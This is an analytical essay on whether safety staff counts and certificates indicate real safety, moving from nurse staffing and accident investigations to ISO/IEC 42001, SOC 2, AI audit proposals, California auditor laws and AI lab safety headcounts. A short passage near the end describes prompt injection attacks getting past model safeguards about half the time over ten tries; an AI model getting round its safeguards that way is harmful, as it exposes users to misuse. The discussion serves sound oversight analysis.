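Aiken, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction*, studied 232,342 surgical patients at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. They asked 10,184 nurses how many patients each had looked after on their last shift, and averaged the answers for each hospital. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death within 30 days of admission (odds ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.12) and 7% higher odds of failure to rescue, meaning death after a complication. About 20 per 1,000 patients in the study died, and going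 from four patients per nurse to eight would mean about five more deaths per 1,000.

The researchers adjusted for 133 patient variables and for each hospital's size, teaching status and technology. The odds ratio was 1.14 before adjustment, 1.09 after adjusting for patients and 1.07 after adjusting for hospitals too. These measured differences therefore account for about half of the unadjusted association. Unmeasured differences, such as better management, may explain some of the rest. The researchers also acknowledge that poor outcomes could cause low staffing, which a study of a single period can't rule out.

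Aiken, Sloane and colleagues (2014), in *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries*, found almost the same result among 422,730 surgical patients at 300 hospitals, with an odds ratio of 1.068 for each extra patient per nurse. But when they adjusted only for country, the ratio was 1.005, or essentially no association. The association appeared once they also adjusted for the patients' illnesses, the hospitals' characteristics and the nurses' education.

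The raw figures for these hospitals show no link between better staffing and fewer deaths. Spanish hospitals averaged 12.7 patients per nurse and Norwegian ones 5.2, yet 1.3% of the surgical patients died in Spain and 1.5% in Norway. The link appears only after adjustment, most likely because better-staffed hospitals treat sicker patients, which hides the benefit of staffing in the raw figures. The finding is therefore only as reliable as the adjustment.

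Both studies also suggest that staff qualifications matter as well as staff numbers. In Pennsylvania, the numbers of less qualified nurses and unlicensed assistants were not associated with patient outcomes. In Europe, each increase of ten percentage points in the share of nurses with a bachelor's degree was associated with 7% lower odds of death.

Some associations are too large to take at face value. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of eight hospitals in Catalonia, reports a 59% lower risk of death among patients on wards with more than 90% of the required nursing hours. Sicker patients require more nursing hours, so they lower a ward's coverage even if the number of nurses stays the same, and they are also more likely to die.

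Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues (2022), in *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service*, compared each ward with itself on different days, so lasting differences between wards, such as equipment or specialty, can't explain their results. An extra 12-hour shift by a registered nurse was associated with about 10% lower odds of death, while extra agency nurses and support workers made no detectable difference. Managers may send extra nurses when patients are sicker, however, which would hide some of the benefit.

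*Consensus Development Project (CDP)* describes a review of 35 studies. The review found strong evidence linking lower staffing with more deaths and falls, but almost all the studies used data from a single period.

### When governments require more nurses

A legal minimum allows a better test because it makes some hospitals hire nurses for reasons that have little to do with their current patients. Queensland, Australia, introduced minimum nurse-to-patient ratios at selected hospitals in 2016. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients, before the change and two years after it.

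The odds of death fell by 11% at the hospitals with minimum ratios (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.84 to 0.95). They rose by 7% at the other hospitals, though that could be due to chance (1.07, 0.97 to 1.17). Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a fall of about 17% relative to the other hospitals, with a rough 95% interval from 7% to 26%.

As in the studies of certified workplaces, some other change at the covered hospitals could explain part of this fall. The size of the fall is some reason to suspect this. McHugh and colleagues estimate that having one fewer patient per nurse lowered the odds of death by 7%. At that rate, staffing alone would explain a 17% fall only if each nurse had about 2.5 fewer patients. *Impact of Nurse Staffing Mandates on Safety Net Hospitals* reports that California's mandate reduced the number of patients per nurse by nearly one. But the Queensland estimates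 are uncertain enough that staffing could still explain most of the fall.

California's nurse staffing law took effect in 2004 and eventually limited nurses on general medical and surgical wards to five patients each. *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of nurses in California and in two states without such a law, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Nurses on these wards had an average of 4.8 patients in California, 6.8 in New Jersey and 6.5 in Pennsylvania. Hospitals with fewer patients per nurse had lower mortality. But the survey took place in 2006, after the law took effect, so it can't show whether the law reduced deaths.

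*The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) compared 294 Californian hospitals before the law (2000 to 2002) and after it (2005 to 2006). The table groups the hospitals by their staffing before the law.

| Patients per nurse before the law | Hospitals | Average patients per nurse, before and after | Failure to rescue, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
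| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06, then 4.71 | 17.7%, then 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43, then 4.27 | 17.1%, then 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57, then 3.90 | 16.8%, then 12.9% |
| Less than 4 | 51 | 3.44, then 3.45 | 16.0%, then 12.7% |

If the 7% association from Pennsylvania were causal, reducing each nurse's load by 2.35 patients should have lowered the failure-to-rescue rate at the first group's 53 hospitals from 17.7% to about 15.5%. The rate did fall to that level, but it fell by more, 3.3 percentage points, at the hospitals whose staffing had not changed, so the first group's decline does not by itself confirm the prediction.

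Cook and colleagues also tried to isolate the staffing changes that the law caused. They used each hospital's distance from the legal limit in 2000 to predict how much its staffing would change, then tested whether failure to rescue fell more where they predicted a larger change. They found no significant effect, but their estimate is imprecise, so a small benefit is still possible. Their comparison of hospitals before the law had implied that failure to rescue rose by only about 2% per extra patient, which would be easy to miss.

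One possible explanation is that hospitals met the ratio partly by giving nurses work that other staff had done. In the 2006 survey, 34% of Californian nurses reported that their hospital had cut its use of unlicensed staff since the law, and 27% reported less support from staff such as cleaners and clerks. Far fewer reported increases. If nurses took over some of that work, the ratio improved more than nursing care did. Cook and colleagues also suggest that extra nurses may help only when combined with other improvements.

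Before the law, better-staffed hospitals reported fewer bedsores, but afterwards they reported more. Cook and colleagues suspect that well-run wards had become more careful about diagnosing bedsores that patients already had on arrival, and that the records did not reliably separate these from new ones, so they stopped using the measure. As with near misses, better-staffed hospitals may find and record more harm.

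Other research on California is similarly inconclusive. *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* compared California hospitals with hospitals in states without a minimum staffing law. California Healthline reported that the study's results on quality were mixed and that the nurses' union behind the law disputed the conclusions. *Assessing the Impact of California's Nurse Staffing Ratios on Hospitals* found that the law increased the use of registered nurses but had no clear impact on quality.

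A patient choosing between two similar hospitals can reasonably prefer the one with more nurses. The case for requiring a particular nurse-to-patient ratio is weaker because the results from Queensland and California conflict.

### Magnet hospitals

Magnet recognition is an American credential for hospitals with excellent nursing. It partly reflects staffing, because hospitals that attract and keep nurses can staff their wards more easily. *An Integrated Analysis of Nurse Staffing and Related Variables* cites 1994 research that found death rates 4.6% lower at Magnet hospitals than at others. At that time, "Magnet" meant hospitals that nursing experts had picked in the early 1980s for their success in attracting nurses. The formal credential came later, so it can't have caused the difference.

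Friese and colleagues (2015) studied older surgical patients over a 13-year period when the Magnet credential was already well established. Patients at Magnet hospitals were 7.7% less likely to die within 30 days, but hospitals did not improve after receiving the credential. As with certified workplaces in Denmark, the credential seems to identify organisations that were already safer. This is still useful to patients, who would struggle to find out how a hospital staffs its wards or treats its nurses.

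### Nurses can act on what they notice

Nurses are an imperfect comparison for safety staff at a technology company. In an abstract for the *European Academy of Nursing Science 2016 Summer Conference*, Walter Sermeus describes nurses as both caring for patients and guarding their safety. The second role resembles that of a safety monitor, and workload clearly matters to it. In the 2006 survey, 33% of nurses in California reported that their workload caused them to miss changes in patients' conditions, compared with 41% in New Jersey.

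But nurses also deliver much of the care whose results researchers measure. If a patient's breathing worsens, a nurse can often start helping at once, and a doctor she calls will usually want to help too. A safety reviewer who finds a fault in a product has to convince someone else to fix it, and that person may have promised customers a launch date. Extra nurses can therefore save lives through their own work, whereas extra reviewers reduce harm only if other people act on their findings:

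problems fixed = problems found × share that managers act on

Suppose 20 reviewers find 40 serious problems a year and managers fix 10% of them, or four. Doubling the team might raise the number found to 60, since the easiest problems turn up first, and managers would then fix six. If the company instead kept 20 reviewers but let them block a launch until managers had fixed half of the problems, they would fix 20. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how doubling a safety team could help less than giving the existing team more authority.

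### When more safety staff go with more accidents

Safety officers at factories and building sites are a closer comparison, because they mostly advise and inspect. There seems to be much less research on how their numbers relate to injuries than there is on nurses. The raw figures are also easy to misread, because firms hire safety officers in response to dangerous work or a recent injury.

In this invented example, each safety officer per 1,000 workers prevents 10% of the injuries that a firm would otherwise have.

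| Firm | Injuries per 100 workers with no safety officers | Safety officers per 1,000 workers | Actual injuries per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse A | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Warehouse B | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Steelworks C | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Steelworks D | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Safety officers prevent injuries at all four firms, yet the correlation between officers and injuries across the firms is about +0.88. A researcher who pooled the firms could conclude that safety officers cause accidents. Comparing warehouses only with warehouses, and steelworks only with steelworks, gives the correct, negative correlation. Grouping firms this way requires knowing how dangerous their work is, which is easy for steelworks and warehouses but much harder for two companies in a new industry.

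Reverse causation is a different problem. When employers hire safety staff in response to injuries, a snapshot can make staffing look worse than it is, and a comparison over time can make it look better. Suppose a factory averages four injuries a year, has eight in one unlucky year and hires a safety officer that December because of them. A survey at the end of the year will record a new officer and eight injuries, so the officer will look harmful. The next year, regression to the mean will probably bring injuries back to about four even if the officer does nothing, and the officer will appear to have halved them in a before-and-after comparison.

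The nursing mandates avoid much of this problem because a law, rather than the previous year's accidents, prompted the hiring. No comparable natural experiment exists for most kinds of safety staff.

### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Banks employ people to limit the risks that their traders and lenders take, and these employees are a good comparison for safety reviewers. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli combined six items into an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large American bank holding companies.

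| Item in the index | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer | Presence |
| The officer is an executive | Authority |
| The officer is among the five best-paid executives | Authority |
| The officer's pay relative to the chief executive's | Authority |
| The board's risk committee has an independent director with banking experience | Expertise |
| The committee meets more often than is typical | Activity |

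Banks with a higher score before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower exposure to extreme losses in the next. Because the score came first, it is less likely that losses had changed it, but both could still have a common cause. A cautious board may pay its risk officer well and also avoid risky loans, in which case the officer's standing would predict smaller losses without causing them.

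No item in the index counts risk management staff. The closest item records whether the bank has one particular officer, so the study can't show that the number of staff doesn't matter. It does show that an outsider could have predicted something about a bank's losses mostly from pay and rank, which listed companies often have to disclose.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns during the financial crisis than those where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Lehman Brothers illustrates why having a chief risk officer isn't enough. Its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, had objected to some of the risks the bank was taking, and in 2007 it moved her to a government policy job. Lehman collapsed the following year.

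### Columbia and the 737 MAX

Accident investigations show in more detail how safety staff can fail to prevent harm. On 16 January 2003, insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing to assess the damage, but mission managers did not pursue the request. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

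The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported later that year that NASA's safety staff had attended the meetings about the foam but had gone along with the analysis instead of challenging it. The safety offices got much of their money from the shuttle programme, which they were supposed to question. NASA had cut the shuttle workforce heavily in the 1990s, and a shortage of people may have contributed to wider problems. But more safety staff in the same position would probably not have helped with the foam, since engineers had already noticed the strike and asked for the images.

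The board recommended that NASA headquarters directly fund a technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule, and that only this authority be able to waive technical requirements. A programme manager who wanted to fly despite a known fault would then need permission from someone who gained nothing from launching on time.

Boeing had many people checking the safety of its 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft during development and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed and judged acceptable.

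Roughly 1,500 Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis as authorised representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. They were supposed to protect the regulator's interests, but Boeing paid them and decided on their careers. Independence was also a problem within the FAA. Barkett and colleagues recount that congressional investigators found that managers there had overruled engineers who raised concerns about certification.

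The investigators also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised representatives. Of those who answered, 39% felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show that pressure affected any particular decision about MCAS, but it warned Boeing of a problem among its safety staff almost two years before the first crash. Counting those staff would not have revealed that problem.

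## What AI developers' certificates attest

A certificate could record some of what a count of safety staff leaves out, such as who can stop a release and whether employees can object without harming their careers. How much it records depends on what the standard requires and what the auditor examines. The best-known standard for AI developers is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023.

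### Inside an AI management system

A company that wants the certificate has to run an AI management system. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a certifier's guide for customers, describes this system as the policies, processes and controls that govern how a company develops and uses AI. Before the certification audit, the company has to define the system's scope, identify risks and controls across the life of its AI products, audit itself and have its managers review the results.

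The company chooses the scope and writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which the standard requires but doesn't supply. It then assesses each risk, decides what to do about it, and separately assesses how its AI could affect people and society.

The company chooses controls from an annex that lists 38 in nine groups, on subjects such as data, the AI life cycle and information for users. It can leave some out or add its own as long as it records its reasons in a statement of applicability, so two certified developers may have quite different sets of controls.

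Suppose a developer sells a coding agent and recognises that the agent might delete a customer's files. It decides that one deletion per million sessions is acceptable, limits the agent's permissions, makes a named engineer responsible for the limits and reviews the logs every month. A competitor takes the same steps but accepts 100 deletions per million sessions. Both could conform to the standard, though the competitor's customers might lose files 100 times as often.

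The standard requires a company to assign responsibilities and give staff a way to report concerns, but it doesn't require that anyone responsible for safety be able to block a launch. A company can show an auditor that it has a reporting channel even if employees are afraid to use it, though a good auditor might learn of their fear from interviews.

DNV notes that ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure with other ISO standards, including ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 27001 for information security. A company certified to those standards already has many of the required processes, such as internal audits and management reviews, so getting the new certificate takes less work.

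### From the first audit to renewal

Certifiers audit a new applicant in two stages. In stage 1, they read the documents, check the scope and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to check whether the company does what its documents describe. They report any departure from the standard as a nonconformity. The company must correct major nonconformities before it gets the certificate, but a plan to correct minor ones is usually enough. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year and a full audit before renewal.

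Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, report that IBM completed the certification process in under three months with no nonconformities. They credit the company's mature governance. They may be right, but auditors see only a sample, so a clean audit can miss a fair number of lapses. If ten of a company's 200 release records lack a required approval, an auditor who picks ten records at random has about a 59% chance of seeing none of the faulty ones.

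The rules for certifiers are newer than some of the certificates. CEPA reports that ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that audit AI management systems, came out in 2025. Britain's accreditation service approved BSI as its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026. Anthropic already had its certificate, from a certifier that the American accreditor had recognised in 2024.

Certification applies to the management system, so a new model can come under an existing certificate without a separate audit. A developer that releases a major model every two months will release about six between yearly audits. The auditor can review the records of those releases afterwards but doesn't have to approve any of them beforehand.

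### What the auditor does not test

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The model gives useful help on 8 of 40 tasks. The developer's rule allows a release if the number is below 10, so the developer releases the model. An auditor can check that the procedure required this test, that staff ran it and that the right manager approved the result. The auditor doesn't repeat the test or judge whether the tasks were hard enough or the limit of 10 was sensible.

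Anthropic's announcement lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements of its certified framework. Anthropic runs these tests itself. The certificate provides outside evidence that the company has a process for running them, but it does not independently measure what Claude can do. CEPA similarly notes that certification does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude or that ChatGPT's answers are always correct.

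An auditor also does not decide whether a release was wise. The right people can meet, with a complete risk assessment and careful minutes, and still make a reckless decision because they all want to launch before a competitor. Conversely, an auditor could report a nonconformity if a cautious developer delays a model after an informal conversation and does not record its reasons.

A management system audit could prevent some bad releases. If a company has no rule about who approves a launch, an auditor who insists on one makes it harder for an executive to skip the safety team. How much this helps depends on what the company does when the safety team objects, and the records an auditor samples may include few such cases or none.

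### Who holds the certificate, and for what

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025 and called itself one of the first frontier AI labs to have one. Microsoft had one from the certifier Mastermind by March 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI lists the standard on its security page under "Our accreditations", although ISO's term is "certification". The certificates differ widely in scope.

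| Developer | What the certificate covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models | OpenAI |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Microsoft |
| IBM | Granite language models | Gauthier and Leist |
| AWS and Google | Parts of their AI operations | CEPA |

OpenAI's certificate has a broad scope that covers products and models, while Microsoft's covers an office assistant and a chat product. A hospital that buys another Microsoft AI service would learn little about it from the Copilot certificate. OpenAI's scope description doesn't make clear whether it includes an agent that only OpenAI's own researchers use, inside a test environment. A buyer who cares about that has to read the certificate and probably ask the company. Anthropic and Microsoft both make their certificates available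 online.

Meta and xAI are not on CEPA's list of certificate holders, but the list isn't a register, so either company may still hold a certificate.

### Security reports and certificates

Many AI developers also hold older credentials for information security, such as SOC 2 reports. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for these reports, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, though only security is compulsory. In a Type 1 report, an accountant gives an opinion on whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

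For example, a company might have a rule that employees lose access to its systems within a day of leaving. For a Type 1 report, the accountant would check that the rule and the means to enforce it exist. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would also check when each person in a sample of former employees lost access. Because the accountant can count exceptions, this test comes closer to outcome data than a management system audit often does.

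OpenAI has a Type 2 report on its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models) and its business versions of ChatGPT. The report covers every category except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Even an audit of that category would not show whether a chatbot's medical advice is sound. OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, so users of the free version of ChatGPT can't assume it applies to them. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has a table showing which audits cover which enterprise products.

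Under ISO 27001, as under ISO/IEC 42001, a company assesses its own risks, chooses controls and explains what it left out. The two standards mostly address different harms. Good security protects customer data and makes a model harder to steal, which matters a great deal if the model could help an attacker. But a company can keep a dangerous model very secure and still sell access to it without adequate safeguards. No good study has yet examined whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches.

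### Tests of a product

Newer schemes examine products as well as management. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three that BSI announced on 14 October 2026.

One BSI test covers applications built on large language models, such as chatbots and tools that summarise documents. It can measure how often the answers are correct, whether they are consistent with the facts and relevant to the question, and how toxic they are. BSI tests the finished application, including the customer's own data, prompts and filters, which is sensible because the same model can work well in a bank's chatbot and badly in a pharmacy's. But a good result for the bank's chatbot shows little about how the developer will handle its next model, and none of these measures would reveal whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack.

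BSI will also assess how well a company manages the risks of a particular AI product, using a voluntary American framework and another ISO standard. Companies that pass get a certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark. This assessment is narrower than ISO/IEC 42001, so a buyer can at least tell which product BSI examined, but it still evaluates how the company manages risks.

BSI's remaining scheme covers biometric systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, including remote identification and emotion recognition. BSI reviews the technical documents, the quality management system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. The scheme is a pilot because BSI doesn't yet have the official designation it needs to issue the certificates the law requires. The EU has postponed the requirements for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

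BSI promotes its services with a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them. This is evidence that buyers want certificates, but it does not show whether the certificates are trustworthy.

### What a signature attests

A company that signs a voluntary code makes a promise about its future conduct. Usually nobody examines the company first, so a signature is weaker evidence of its current practices than a certificate. But journalists and employees can later compare the company's conduct with the promise.

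Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a voluntary one-page accord that executives of six technology companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the controls work, and to accept audits and outside evaluations. If they do hire auditors, the audit results will be much better evidence of safety performance than the signatures.

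The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight, because signatories can use it to show that they meet duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The legal duties also apply to companies that refused to sign, so refusing doesn't prove that a company ignores them.

In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues count at least 12 companies that have their own frontier AI safety frameworks. These policies describe how a company will test its most capable models and what it will do if they reach certain levels of dangerous capability. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, they directly address risks such as models helping people develop biological weapons. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, and many of the measures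 are voluntary.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on labelling the origin of AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders can look for a watermark but can't inspect the security of a data centre. Companies may have neglected the work that outsiders couldn't see, as Akerlof's argument about hidden quality would predict. Or they may have done the work and kept it secret for security reasons, which an outside researcher would have trouble distinguishing from neglect.

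### Documented controls and real outcomes

A company can keep every promise and pass every audit without knowing whether its controls prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that reported on their AI risk management under a voluntary G7 scheme. Most combined numerical measures with expert judgement, but few published their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. Bengio and colleagues also cite studies which found that even leading firms with formal safety frameworks often lack a system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

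The 20 organisations volunteered to report, so they may well be more careful than the average AI company, though some could have done checks that they didn't report. The finding is best taken as evidence that outsiders rarely get to see such checks, and as a fairly strong hint that many companies don't do them.

Attacks on AI models show why the check matters. In a prompt injection attack, someone gives a model text designed to get around its safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time. If each try has the same independent chance p of succeeding, then

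1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5

which gives p of about 6.7%. A developer could therefore document that its safeguards block 93% of attacks, and an auditor could confirm that this figure is accurate, while a persistent attacker would still get through half the time. Real tries aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure, so the true gap could be larger.

To validate the control, the developer would have to find out how often attackers get through in practice, for example by searching a sample of its logs for attacks the safeguards missed. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to monitor performance and respond to problems, but a company chooses what to monitor and may choose the percentage of attacks blocked.

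### The case for the present certificates

The best argument for ISO/IEC 42001 certification is that many companies would realistically have no outside check without it. An auditor from another firm reads the company's documents, interviews staff and can refuse the certificate. A company that only publishes a safety framework doesn't have to pass such an examination. Auditors depend on the companies they audit for their fees, which weakens the check, but they can still find that a company has no incident procedure or has never assessed the risks of its main product.

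Assigning responsibilities to named people also has some value. If the logs show an agent deleting files but nobody is assigned to read them, the problem may continue for months. A named engineer might miss it too, but her manager would know whom to ask. CEPA quotes Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a video company, who credits the standards with giving the company structure around AI risk, data security and privacy. A small company that had handled these informally may change a lot while getting certified.

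Certificates can also make later audits cheaper. A regulator examining a certified developer will find a list of risks, a set of controls and several years of records, much as Gujarat's reformers could build on the old pollution audits.

Evidence from workplace safety gives some further support for treating certification as a sign of safety performance. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the workplace standard OHSAS 18001 didn't set a level of safety, but certified workplaces in the United States and Denmark had fewer accidents than similar uncertified ones. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have a comparable record of outcomes. The analogy is also limited because factories learn about unsafe machines from frequent minor injuries, while an AI developer might have no warning before a rare and very severe failure.

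The certificates are least useful for comparing leading developers, because each developer sets its own acceptable level of risk and the certificates differ in scope. Someone choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI can't use ISO/IEC 42001 to learn which has the more dangerous model or the better safeguards. The certificate does more harm if the buyer then stops asking about these things. Certification can also hurt competition. CEPA points out that small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors that large companies can easily afford.

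It seems reasonable to ask why a developer has no certificate, at least if it is a large company selling to hospitals or banks. A certificate seems to be only weak evidence about anything beyond whether the developer has a working process.

### Levels of assurance

Several proposals aim to make AI audits more informative. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information, such as model internals, governance records and staff interviews. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, how it makes safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. This would let them investigate much of what an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor takes from the company's own records.

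The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about particular systems. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine more of the company. At the highest level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

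The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. A high level doesn't mean that the company is safe, because a thorough audit could show with high confidence that its safeguards are poor. If the levels become widely used, companies will probably advertise theirs, and buyers will need to read the findings as well.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, because a change to the model, for example, could make an audit misleading within days or weeks. Companies would need new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between. To protect auditors' independence, they propose disclosure of financial ties, rules against shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They also warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise.

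Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that test or certify AI and could benefit from demand for audits. Their estimate of how much audits would improve safety therefore needs independent support, which so far comes mostly from other industries. Their affiliations are not a reason to dismiss the proposal, since people who have audited AI companies know where they lack access.

### Finding enough auditors

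Auditing of this kind needs many more skilled auditors than exist today. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out the British government's ambitions for the industry. It counts over 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The roadmap suggests that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30% a year. Independent providers are still a fairly small part of the market.

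Growth that fast could easily lower quality, because new firms would have to compete for clients before they had a reputation for accuracy. The roadmap presents assurance partly as a source of economic growth, and a government with that aim may be reluctant to close down bad auditors. The government website now labels the roadmap as published under the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, and a later government may not share its ambitions.

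### California's rules for auditors

California has gone further by regulating the auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the Assembly bill, said that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws do not require any developer to get an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, although the CBS headline suggests they do.

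California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state and bars unregistered ones starting in 2029. *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the law covers assessments of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit may therefore fall outside the law unless the company also uses it to show legal compliance.

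Registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have interests expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company. They must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations in their reports and keep the records for at least ten years. These are good rules, but Gujarat's were also strict on paper. The Californian rules that Mondaq describes don't include the random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements that Gujarat's reformers added.

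SB 813 adds a voluntary, higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That gives developers a reason to pay for an audit. It could also attract them to lenient auditors, so the audits' reliability depends heavily on how readily the state suspends bad auditors. The law lets companies reuse work from ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 audits after someone has checked it for gaps, so current certificates would become a base for later audits.

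OpenAI supported the laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it expects them to add a separate Californian regime while national and international standards are still developing.

Newsom then issued an executive order on 18 September that brought some deadlines forward. The state now has to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and open its register of auditors during 2027. The order also gave officials until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether verification organisations should work inside frontier developers' offices and verify their safety frameworks and risk assessments. Auditors permanently on site could notice a rushed release as it happened, which auditors who visit once a year can't do, but they might also become too friendly with the people they audit.

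### A standards body run by the developers

The largest developers want to write common standards themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI had confirmed the plan. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

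Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes a body that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The incident-reporting standards could be the most useful of these, because developers' incident counts are currently hard to compare. But the plan as reported didn't set out any enforcement powers.

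The companies modeled the AI authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. But FINRA's power comes from law. Most brokerages that deal with the public have to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Without similar legal backing, the AI authority couldn't stop a developer that disliked a ruling from leaving. It is probably closer to Responsible Care in its early years, when the chemical industry asked for pledges but rarely punished anyone.

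Membership is another difficulty. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to be responsible for its own products. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, adds that the authority did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models at first. Some people in the industry feared that the standards could become a barrier to those competitors. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, doubted that a new organisation would solve the problem and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to public worry about risks.

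## Counts of safety staff at AI developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all declined to say how many people they employ on safety, so outsiders have to estimate the number from public sources such as LinkedIn profiles, job advertisements and research papers. They also have to decide who counts as safety staff, which an industry standard could settle.

### 373 people out of 11,000

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a column that Mint republished, gives an estimate of 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees, so the share working on safety was at most about 3.4%.

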